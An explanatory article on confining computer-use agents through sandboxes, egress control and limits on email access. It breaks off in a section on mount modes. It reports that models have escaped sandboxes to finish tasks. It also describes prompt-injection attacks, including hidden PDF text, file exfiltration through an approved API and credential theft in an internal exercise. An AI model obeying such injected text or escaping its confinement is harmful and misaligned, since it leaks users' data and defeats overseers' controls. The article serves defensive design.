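# Sandboxing Computer-Use Agents: Containment, Accidental File Deletion, and Limits on Email and Messaging Access

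## What computer-use agents are and why developers confine them

A computer-use agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating software through a command line, a web browser, or the screen, mouse and keyboard. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while an agent can rename files, run programs or send messages itself. The most widely used agents, Claude Code and Codex, write software and are made by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively. Similar products now do office work such as sorting documents, filling in web forms and handling mail. Because an agent's mistakes affect real files and accounts, developers usually confine it by limiting what it can access and enforcing those limits from outside the model.

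### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions that some of that text requests. The harness describes the available tools to the model, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and its inputs. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the input it uses to produce its next output. Then the model outputs another tool call or a final answer.

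Developers call this cycle the agent loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's current guide for programmers, illustrates it with a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Partway through, the model outputs a tool call for a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down, then another for a new screenshot. The harness clicks, captures the screen and returns the image, and the model uses the image to choose the next step. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call, or when the harness reaches a preset number of rounds. A single session can run to hundreds of rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents misuse file access.

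The model acts on the computer only through the harness, which can refuse an action, ask the user about it, or run it somewhere harmless. Claude can return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and another click, so Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action, not once per response. Shell commands are harder to check because the harness has only the text of the command, which may look safe even if the program it starts reads or changes files all over the disk.

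An agent that runs on its user's machine normally has the user's privileges, because operating systems grant access largely according to which account started a program. Unless someone restricts it, an agent asked to tidy one folder can also open the user's SSH key (a file used to log in to other computers), read their tax returns and delete their photographs, though the task requires none of that access.

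### The vocabulary, on one task

Suppose that someone asks an agent to tidy a folder called Receipts, delete the duplicates, and email the total to an accountant.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network connections and processes an agent can use, by means the agent can't control. In a sandbox built for this task, the agent can delete a duplicate receipt but not a photograph, regardless of what the model outputs or why. The Receipts folder is the workspace, the part of the disk the agent may change. Egress control limits which outside network destinations a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send the user's SSH key to a stranger, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system until it escaped the sandbox and regained network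 access.

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. An agent confined to the Receipts folder could lose only the receipts, while one with full access to the user's account could lose everything the user keeps on the machine.

An approval prompt lets the user allow or block a single action before the agent takes it. For example, the harness might display a command that would delete fourteen files and wait for the user to click. This safeguard depends on how carefully the user reads each prompt. Users tend to pay less attention as prompts accumulate, a problem called approval fatigue, and may approve the fortieth without reading it.

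A connector gives an agent access to an outside account or service, such as Gmail or the workplace chat program Slack. With a Gmail connector, the agent can write to the accountant without opening a browser. The message goes out through Google's servers under the user's name, so limits on the agent's access to the user's disk do not affect it.

Prompt injection happens when an agent follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. One of the receipts might be a PDF from an invented supplier, with an instruction in white type on a white page to forward the whole folder to some address. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's instruction as text, and may fail to tell them apart.

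Context compaction replaces a long session's history with a shorter summary when the session fills the model's context window, the amount of material it can take in at once. If the user wrote at the start, "Don't send anything until I have checked the total", and the summary omits it, the model continues without that instruction. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot solve this, since the instruction is no longer in the context.

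### Three sources of harm

In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers published *How we contain Claude across products*, which describes how the company confines its agents and where the confinement failed. It groups the risks by source: a user who misdirects the agent, a model that does something nobody asked for, and an outside attacker.

An agent that does as it is told can cause damage even when the user means no harm. Someone tidying receipts might select the whole Documents folder by mistake, approve a command without understanding it, or grow tired of a safety check and tell the agent to get around it.

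A model can misbehave even when nobody gives it a bad instruction. The agent might mistake two lunches at the same price for duplicates and delete one of the receipts, or email the total to someone else who has the accountant's first name. Before OpenAI released Operator, an early browser agent, it measured such mistakes by running the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected everyday tasks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. Three of those five involved email. The model sent one message to the wrong recipient and twice wrongly removed labels in bulk. The other two were a misdated medication reminder and a wrong food order. OpenAI estimated that asking the user to confirm consequential actions cut the risk by about 90%.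 These rates come from a small sample and a model from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about present agents, but the kinds of mistake are still a fair guide to what can go wrong.

More capable models do not eliminate this source of harm. Anthropic found that they misread situations less often but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions nobody had written down. Its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. In the receipts job, an agent that cannot open a locked spreadsheet might similarly find the password in another file and use it.

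The outside attacker in this example is whoever planted the white text in the PDF. Attackers can also target the software around the model by conventional means, such as exploiting a flaw in the harness or in the proxy that filters the model's network traffic.

The borders between the categories are not firm. OpenAI's earlier scheme, from January 2025, also had three parts (the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned"), but OpenAI discussed prompt injection as a kind of model mistake, while Anthropic assigns it to the attacker. An attack can also come through a well-meaning user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The employee did, unaware that it contained an instruction to steal credentials.

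Developers confine agents in large part because attacks, user carelessness and model errors are hard to separate. A filter trained to spot injected text doesn't protect against a careless user, and warning the user doesn't keep a model from misjudging which files are duplicates. A sandbox boundary works the same way whatever the cause. If the password file never enters the sandbox, nobody can extract it from there, even if the developer didn't predict who would try.

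### From a separate machine to the user's own desktop

Programmers isolated untrusted software long before language models existed. Their two standard tools were the virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the container, a lighter alternative that separates programs while they share the core of the host's operating system. Developers of computer-use agents adopted these tools with the first releases.

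Anthropic announced computer use as a public beta for developers on October 22, 2024, in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, tried it the same day and described it in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024). Anthropic did not host a computer for the model to control, he explained, so users had to supply one. The official demonstration ran in a container with its own Linux desktop. Anthropic's documentation for the release, *Computer use (beta)*, advised developers to use a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, keep login details away from the model, restrict internet access to a list of approved domains, and have a person confirm consequential decisions. It gave prompt injection as a reason for isolating the model. In an update to his post, Willison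 linked to a demonstration by security researcher Johann Rehberger in which a web page took over the agent with little more than a request to download and launch a file.

Messaging was already a special case. Anthropic limited Claude's ability to create accounts and to generate or share content on social and communications platforms.

OpenAI extended the separate-machine approach with Operator, released on January 23, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that uses a remote browser, away from the user's files, and should ask for approval before it sends an email. Operator also required supervision on email sites, pausing when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent that July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) again lists a remote browser, but adds a terminal with limited network access and connectors to outside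 sources such as Google Drive.

The advice for people who build their own agents has hardly changed. Anthropic now states that computer use requires a sandboxed environment. OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends an isolated browser or virtual machine, with a human in the loop for high-impact actions. A companion OpenAI guide warns against giving the container access to personal files or credentials.

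Products confine agents in different ways. Codex runs on the user's machine, and by default OpenAI turns off its network access and has the operating system restrict it, typically to the current workspace. Of the six major coding harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, only two turn on a sandbox by default, and both offer to rerun a blocked command outside it. Three let the user turn a sandbox on, and one has none. When Anthropic described Cowork, its agent for office work, in May 2026, Cowork ran code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the work now takes place in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and the only local folders Claude can reach are those the user has connected.

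Yet agents now also run on ordinary desktops, which the advice of 2024 steered developers away from. Anthropic began letting Claude operate a user's own Mac in March 2026 and added Windows in April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). Claude takes over the screen only when it has no connector or other tool for the job, and it needs the user's permission for each application. Once the user grants permission, little else restricts Claude, and Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".

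### Two trade-offs

Confinement makes an agent less useful. Claude runs code for ordinary chat users in a container where it can do very little damage, as Anthropic notes, but the same isolation keeps it from working on the files on anyone's computer. Tight sandboxes also break legitimate work, because programs routinely need settings and shared components from outside the project folder. But going without a sandbox is awkward too. David Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the Windows version had none when he joined the Codex team in September 2025, so users had to choose between approving nearly every command and letting the agent do anything. A good sandbox improves on both options, but it doesn't protect the files the agent is allowed to change, so an agent that may edit the Receipts folder can still ruin it.

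Giving an agent access to email or messaging creates risks for the user and for other people. An agent that can read a mailbox takes in text from anyone who knows the address, so attackers can send it malicious instructions. If it can also send messages, it can pass on whatever it has read, and its mistakes can't be undone once other people have read them. The sandbox offers little protection here, because the user has deliberately given the agent access to something outside it. Anthropic acknowledges that Cowork's isolation protects the computer but does not change what Claude can read or do through the access the user has granted. Without the mailbox, though, the agent cannot finish the receipts job, and the user has to write to the accountant.

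The evidence on how these trade-offs turn out is uneven. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of file misuse from February 2024 to March 2026. These reports can show how agents cause damage and how bad it gets, but not how often it happens, because people do not report sessions in which nothing went wrong. Developers have the usage records needed to calculate rates, and they choose which ones to publish. Their design documents explain what a sandbox should stop, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it has stopped. Controlled experiments can compare safeguards on identical tasks, but they use invented files and mail. The few live studies with working accounts are more realistic but lack that comparison. Product rules, such as blocking sending by default, indicate what a developer considers too risky, and that judgement may rest on data that outsiders never see.

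## The argument for confinement and for keeping agents off email

The case for confinement has three premises. A computer-use agent will sometimes do something its user does not want, no instruction or filter reliably prevents this, and the resulting harm depends on what the agent can reach. If all three are true, limiting an agent's reach limits the harm, even while nobody knows how to make the agent itself reliable. The case against connecting agents to email adds a fourth premise, that a mailbox lets strangers put text in front of the agent and gives it a way to send data out. Connecting one therefore removes much of the protection a sandbox provides. Most of this reasoning is older than language models.

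### Three ideas from computer security

In the early 1970s, many customers shared each large computer, and some ran programs that belonged to other people. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could let such a program work on private data without it passing the data to the program's owner. The program could harm the customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the data. Lampson observed that bad work leaves evidence in the wrong results, while a leak generally leaves no sign. Similarly, a user will probably notice if an agent deletes a folder of receipts, but may never learn that it sent a copy to a stranger.

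Lampson identified three ways a program could leak data. It might store the data where its owner could later read it. It might use a legitimate channel, an output the job requires, such as a bill whose amount encodes a few bits of the data. Or it might use a covert channel, one not designed to carry information, such as slowing the computer down in a pattern that another program can detect. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent all three, but Lampson judged that rule "quite impractical". He proposed instead that the customer determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels.

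In the receipts job from the previous section, the email to the accountant is a legitimate channel, and no sandbox can close it without preventing the task. Under Lampson's proposal, the user would have to decide the recipient and the contents, for instance by reading the draft before it goes out. Lampson's customer in 1973 feared the program's owner, but an agent's user has more to fear from whoever writes the text the agent reads.

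Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They valued the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it applies to a well-behaved agent as much as to a hijacked one. The receipts agent needs permission only to change one folder and write to one address.

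Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to list what a program may do rather than what it may not do. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. A user who tries to name every folder an agent must leave alone will probably forget one.

The third idea comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, and let it write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in that same directory. The operating system found that the compiler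 had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy explained that the compiler held some authority from the company and some from the user, and had no way to indicate which it was using for which job.

An agent that reads mail has much the same problem. It acts with its user's authority on text that comes partly from strangers, so it can carry out a stranger's request with the user's rights. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, the user would give it one for the debugging file, and a file name typed by a user would no longer give the compiler access to anything else. Similarly, a user would give the agent access to a set of receipts and one address instead of a disk and a mailbox. This would not fully solve the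 agent's problem, because a language model takes in the user's request and the stranger's text as one sequence, whereas programmers can write a compiler that keeps its two jobs apart.

### Probability and damage

Instructions such as "never delete anything outside Receipts", better training, and filters that look for suspicious behaviour all make an unwanted deletion less likely. Anthropic says these measures affect what an agent tends to do, but not what it can do. A sandbox removes the agent's ability to delete files outside that folder, whatever the cause of the mistake.

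An operating system has to stay secure whatever its users type, since attackers can deceive users. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue that the software around a language model should likewise treat the model as an untrusted user, and should enforce its limits even when an attacker controls everything the model outputs. They studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and three similar systems. People extend these agents with add-ons called skills. Under least privilege, a skill that fetches the weather forecast would have no access to email.

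The argument has a simple mathematical form. The expected loss from a task is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage if it happens:

expected loss = probability × damage

The figures in this table are invented, and assume that a serious error destroys everything the agent can reach.

| Agent | Chance of a serious error per task | Value within reach | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
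| Older model, one folder | 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $0.20 |
| Newer model, whole account | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $2.00 |
| Newer model, one folder | 1 in 10,000 | $200 | $0.02 |

The newer model makes a tenth as many errors, but its user has given it access to a hundred times as much data, so the expected loss is ten times as high. Confining the model to one folder preserves the benefit of its lower error rate.

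Access does grow in practice. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It also said it had held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high. In both cases Anthropic treated damage as separate from error rate, but it gives no figures for expected losses, so neither statement shows that they have risen.

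The formula understates the problem in two ways. First, it relies on an average, and no number of successful sessions will make up for losing the only copy of someone's photographs. Second, the probability is not fixed when the cause is an attacker. Security products often claim to stop "95% of attacks", which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from failure. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near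 zero.

External limits can fail too, even when they work as designed. In one case that outsiders reported to Anthropic, Cowork's network filter let the agent connect to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. The files had leaked through another of Lampson's legitimate channels.

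A limit holds whatever the model does, but only for the thing it restricts. Anthropic closed the gap by rejecting any request that did not carry the session's own credential. That fix works however an attacker words the instruction, whereas a filter that looks for hostile text has to cope with every wording. This is a good reason to prefer external limits, though any particular limit may still be incomplete. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and offered their principles as ways to make the flaws fewer and less serious.

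### Why mail and chat are special

The main question in deciding whether to connect a mailbox is how much more damage the agent could do with it. There are five reasons to think that access to a mailbox adds more potential damage than access to another folder would.

Email lets a stranger put text in front of an agent with nothing more than the user's address, whereas an attacker who works through the user's files first has to get a document onto the disk. Workplace chat has fewer strangers in it, but colleagues can pass on hostile text without meaning to. After the internal exercise in which an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt, staff posted the prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, and the team added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

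An attacker can also use an agent's email access to steal data, without needing to find a software flaw, because the agent is already allowed to send messages. Restricting which servers the agent can reach, known as egress control, does little to prevent this, since the same Gmail or Slack servers deliver messages to both legitimate recipients and attackers. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend also limiting which accounts an agent may contact.

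An agent with email access sends messages in the user's name. The user's accountant will act on a wrong total because it appears to come from the user. A hijacked agent could ask the user's friends for money, and they might well send it. This harm falls on people who never chose to use an agent and may not know one was involved.

The user also cannot take a message back once someone has read it. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it cannot make disclosed information secret again. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the difficulty of controlling information after its release, using the example of a taxpayer who gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a company that compiles mailing lists. In 1975 few computer systems attempted such control, and those that did had incomplete mechanisms; ordinary email still has no mechanism for it.

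Finally, many services reset forgotten passwords through an emailed link, so whoever controls the mailbox may be able to take over a shopping or bank account. Rishi Bhargava, a co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, puts email first in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* for this reason. He recommends giving agents their own identities with limited permissions, a remedy in which a company like his has a commercial interest. Willison illustrates the risk with an invented message that asks an assistant to forward its user's password-reset emails and then delete them from the inbox, which would also hide the theft. Accounts that also require a code from the user's phone are harder to take over this way.

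### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, gave the best-known form of the argument in June 2025. He calls three capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction in untrusted content, collect the user's private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

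An agent can also leak data without sending a message, by putting the data in the address of a web page or image it loads, or of a link it shows the user to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of theft, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But no vendor can do that for people who combine tools from different makers, and Willison thinks these users can stay safe only by avoiding the combination of all three capabilities. A mailbox with permission to send supplies all three through a single connector, which is why email matters so much here.

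Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. It also borrows from a rule for programmers who work on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes that rule, which dates from 2019: a piece of code may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

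- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three at once, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and a person should approve its actions unless another reliable check is available. An agent can also change its combination partway through a task. For example, it might search the open web first, then gain access to internal systems after its ability to communicate has been permanently disabled.

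Meta's rule is broader than the trifecta, which covers only data theft, because it also covers the ability to "change state", for example by deleting a file or altering a payment. Willison welcomed this but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things might do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

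Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the rule then depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". A user might not count a folder of holiday photographs under B, because it contains no secrets. An agent that reads web pages and can delete those photographs would then seem to satisfy the rule. To get the protection Ayzenberg describes, the user has to treat as sensitive everything they would mind losing, as well as everything they would mind a stranger reading.

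### One agent, with each capability removed

Suppose the receipts now arrive by email. The agent reads the inbox, opens the user's Documents folder to update a spreadsheet, and emails the total to the accountant. An attacker posing as a supplier sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to collect the user's tax returns and forward them. An agent with all three capabilities might follow the instruction. Meta describes a similar attack on an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, and the same three changes could be made here.

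The user could have the harness pass on messages only from chosen senders, which would keep strangers' text, including the fake invoice, away from the agent. This filter would also block a genuine receipt from a shop the user had not bought from before, and it would not stop an attacker who had taken over a chosen supplier's account.

Removing private data would mean giving the agent an empty mailbox and no files, which would suit a test but not this job, because the receipts are private. The inbox also holds years of correspondence and any password resets that arrive, so disconnecting the Documents folder does not put private data out of the agent's reach, though a user may believe it does. An agent that can read that inbox and send from it still has all three parts of the trifecta.

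If the user doesn't let the agent send messages, it can still read everything and write drafts for the user to check and send. The agent still does most of the work, and the user spends a few extra seconds on each message. This protection works only if the agent has no other way to send data out, so it must not have unrestricted web access either. It also depends on the user's attention, and Meta cautions that people may confirm a warning without reading it. Even a perfect block on sending would not stop a hidden instruction from making the agent delete messages or put a false total in the draft.

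For this job, sending messages is the capability the agent can most easily do without. An agent whose whole purpose is to answer customers needs to send messages, so following Meta's advice would mean allowing only trusted recipients or having a human approve each reply.

### Objections and replies

These measures do little to prevent accidental deletion. An agent can lack the trifecta and still erase a folder, because no attacker need be involved. Meta says its Rule of Two does not cover an agent's own mistakes. One of its examples is an internal coding agent that can reach some of a company's live systems and change them with little human involvement. The agent satisfies the rule because it reads only text from vetted sources, but it could still destroy a live database by misunderstanding an engineer's request.

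The objection is correct, so the two arguments need separate treatment. Keeping an agent off email mainly protects against theft, impersonation and mistaken messages. Protecting files from deletion requires giving the agent access only to the files it needs and having a way to restore them.

One objection to keeping agents off email is that people have always trusted human assistants with their mail, so they should be able to trust software that makes fewer mistakes. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said in October 2025 that the company wants people eventually to trust its agent as they would their most competent and security-aware colleague. Willison answered that he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and software faces none. That difference matters more for dishonesty than for gullibility,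 since honest people fall for tricks too. Anthropic acknowledges that a human contractor given the same script as Claude in its internal exercise would have done what Claude did.

A better reply is that attacks on a model can be repeated. When Anthropic ran that malicious prompt 25 times, Claude stole the credentials in 24 of the runs. An attacker can test messages on their own copy of a model until one works, then send it to thousands of people who use the same model. Human assistants differ from one another, and attackers can't practise on them in private. Willison grants, however, that OpenAI can watch for new attacks across all its users and respond centrally, so a successful attack may not work for long. Employers also limit what human assistants may do alone. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, which they illustrate with a bank's two-key safe-deposit box, requires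 two parties to agree before an action can go ahead. Requiring a user to approve each outgoing message applies this principle to an agent.

The strongest practical objection is that an agent cut off from communication may not be worth having. Lampson rejected total isolation for a similar reason, and Meta admits that some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background unsupervised, are hard to fit into its rule. Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, the benefit lost by not deploying them grows until it outweighs the risk, provided developers can cap the damage.

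The expected-loss formula can accommodate this, because the user can weigh the risk against the benefit of access. In the invented figures above, access to the whole account adds $1.98 to the expected loss of each task. That is worth it if the access saves the user half an hour, at least for someone who could afford the worst-case loss. If access to one folder would have been enough, the user has taken the extra risk for no benefit. The same comparison applies to email. Permission to send unattended adds little when the task is to sort receipts or draft a note to an accountant, but it completes the trifecta. Stuckey similarly advised people to use OpenAI's agent in their logged-in accounts only for narrow tasks on sites they trust. He said that adding ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than asking the agent to review one's email and take whatever action is needed.

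## How sandboxes for agents are built

For *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) trained a language model to do file tasks with shell commands and built a sandbox to run those commands. They define the sandbox by four conditions, in which P is the command together with every program it starts, W is the workspace, and R is a fixed set of system files that the command may use but not change.

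- writes(P) ⊆ W: the command changes files only in the workspace.
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R: it reads only the workspace and those system files.
- net(P) = ∅: it has no network connections.
- time(P) ≤ T: it finishes within a time limit, which was 10 seconds in their experiments.

The sandbox's limits have to apply to every program a command starts, because one short command can start many others. If an agent processing receipts runs a script to add up the totals, the harness receives only the script's name, but the limits still apply to whatever the script does.

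### How Landlock enforces the file limits

Programs can't normally open, create or delete a file on their own. They have to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which makes the kernel a good place to enforce a limit. Landlock is a feature of the Linux kernel that lets a program restrict itself and everything it starts, without administrator rights. Su and Wen's sandbox runs each command in five steps:

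1. A launcher starts a new process in its own network namespace, a private set of network connections that in this case is empty.
2. The process gives up the ability to gain extra privileges.
3. It gives the kernel a list of paths and the operations permitted on each. For system files these are reading, listing and executing. For the workspace they also include writing, creating and removing.
4. It moves to the workspace and runs the model's command.
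5. A watchdog outside the sandbox ends the command, and anything it has started, if time runs out.

From the third step on, the kernel checks every attempt to use a file against the list, whichever program makes the attempt. A harness that instead searches a command's text for `rm`, the usual deletion command, also has to check for every other way of deleting a file, such as `find -delete` or a line of Python. The command can't undo the restrictions, because a running program can tighten its Landlock limits but never loosen them.

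The list still lets the command delete anything in the workspace. Su and Wen therefore also reject commands whose text matches known patterns for recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it. That check is a text filter, so it has the weakness just described. The receipts agent needs permission to delete duplicates, but the kernel cannot distinguish a duplicate from the only copy of a receipt.

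Commercial products relax two of the four conditions. Agents often have to download software or look something up, so developers filter network access instead of removing it. Many also let commands read far more than W and R.

### Operating-system sandboxes

The lightest design uses the operating system's own features to restrict programs on the user's machine. On a Mac, Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, a sandbox framework built into macOS. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a tool that gives a command its own view of the disk, with some paths missing and others read-only.

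When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can write to the workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. By default, they can still read almost the whole disk. Anthropic warns that this includes files with login details, and the sandbox has no built-in list of such files to block. The user has to name them, or turn on a setting that hides the home directory and other places where people keep files.

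Some files inside the workspace need protection as well. A project folder can contain hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically and outside the sandbox. If a sandboxed command could add a hook, that hook would later run with the user's full privileges. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to Claude Code's settings, hooks for the version-control program Git, and shell startup files.

Anthropic also publishes the sandbox as a separate program, the sandbox runtime, where this protection depends on the operating system. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the macOS version checks for protected files at each write. The Linux version lists them only once, at launch, so it doesn't cover any Git repository the agent creates later in the session.

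An operating-system sandbox has little effect on speed, although some file operations are slightly slower, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Compatibility is a bigger problem. The container program Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, recent versions of Ubuntu Linux block bubblewrap until an administrator changes a setting, and the sandbox doesn't support native Windows. Codex does have a native Windows sandbox, according to OpenAI. On every platform, the agent's commands share a kernel with the user's other programs, so a flaw in that kernel could let a command escape the sandbox.

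### Which parts of the agent are inside

In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Its built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Blocking shell commands from reading a password file therefore doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it, and a list of approved websites for shell commands doesn't restrict the tool that fetches pages.

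Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools, such as one for querying a database, and many connectors work this way. Claude also acts on the user's real desktop when it controls the screen.

Pirch and colleagues argue that a sandbox protects the user only if every effect of the agent has to pass through it. IronClaw, one of the OpenClaw-style agents they studied, runs tools in a restricted WebAssembly environment, but only if it calls them directly, not through an MCP server. Nvidia's NemoClaw puts the entire agent in a sandbox, which the researchers think avoids most of these gaps. Claude Code users can do something similar by starting the whole program inside the sandbox runtime, a container, or a virtual machine. Anthropic tells them to do so before they turn off approval prompts.

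### Containers with gVisor

Programs in an ordinary container use the host's kernel directly. gVisor adds a layer between the programs and the kernel that handles most of the programs' requests, so few reach the host's kernel.

In the chat product claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The code can't reach the user's disk, though Claude can still use any connectors the user has added. The container takes some time to start, but the main drawback is that its files last for only one session, so the agent has no lasting workspace.

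With this design, Anthropic mainly had to protect its own servers and keep each customer's session separate. Its engineers spent most of their review on the parts they had written themselves, because attackers had been testing gVisor for years.

Programmers can also run a coding agent in a container on their own computer. Anthropic publishes an example with a firewall that blocks connections to every destination the user has not approved. The agent can still change the project folder, because the container has to share it with the host for the agent to be useful.

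### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine. Anthropic's documentation rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, written for developers who run agent-generated code, recommends this kind of isolation and a separate environment for each group of users who must not share data.

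Cowork, as Anthropic described it in May 2026, ran a virtual machine on the user's computer with hypervisors from Apple and Microsoft. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel, files and list of running programs. It could access only the chosen workspace and a folder of Claude's settings on the user's disk. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms. It enforced two of them from outside the virtual machine's kernel so that they would still hold if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

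Anthropic chose this design because it concluded that users who can't judge whether an exception is safe need a boundary with no exceptions. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can often judge whether a command is safe. An office worker using Cowork can't be expected to know that `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp".

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside had the authority to let a command out. But whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic later moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault. It considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits whatever code the agent runs. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some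 need to reach programs on the user's computer. It now treats them like any other software a user installs, so whoever adds one has to decide whether to trust it.

Virtual machines take longer to start than the lighter designs. They also make the agent harder to oversee, because the security software many companies use to monitor programs on employees' computers can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

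Some products use smaller virtual machines called microVMs. Docker (2026) offers a free one for coding agents and promises that the user's computer "remains untouched" even when an agent deletes files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the product synchronises the workspace, so the promise presumably doesn't cover the project's files.

| | Claude Code with its sandbox on | claude.ai code execution | Cowork, May 2026 design |
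|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the limit | The user's operating system | gVisor and Anthropic's servers | A hypervisor and a separate kernel |
| User's files that code can change | The workspace and added folders | None on the user's disk | The workspace |
| Main cost | Some programs don't work | No lasting workspace | Slow start, hard to monitor |

A stronger boundary does not necessarily reduce the damage an agent can do. Claude Code's sandbox and Cowork's virtual machine both give Claude access to the workspace, and Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage it in either. A user who gave Cowork the Receipts folder could lose the receipts as easily as with Claude Code's lighter sandbox. Uploading copies to claude.ai would keep the originals safe, but the user would then have to delete the duplicates by hand.

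### Mount modes and links

Mounting a folder makes it available inside a container or virtual machine. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion.

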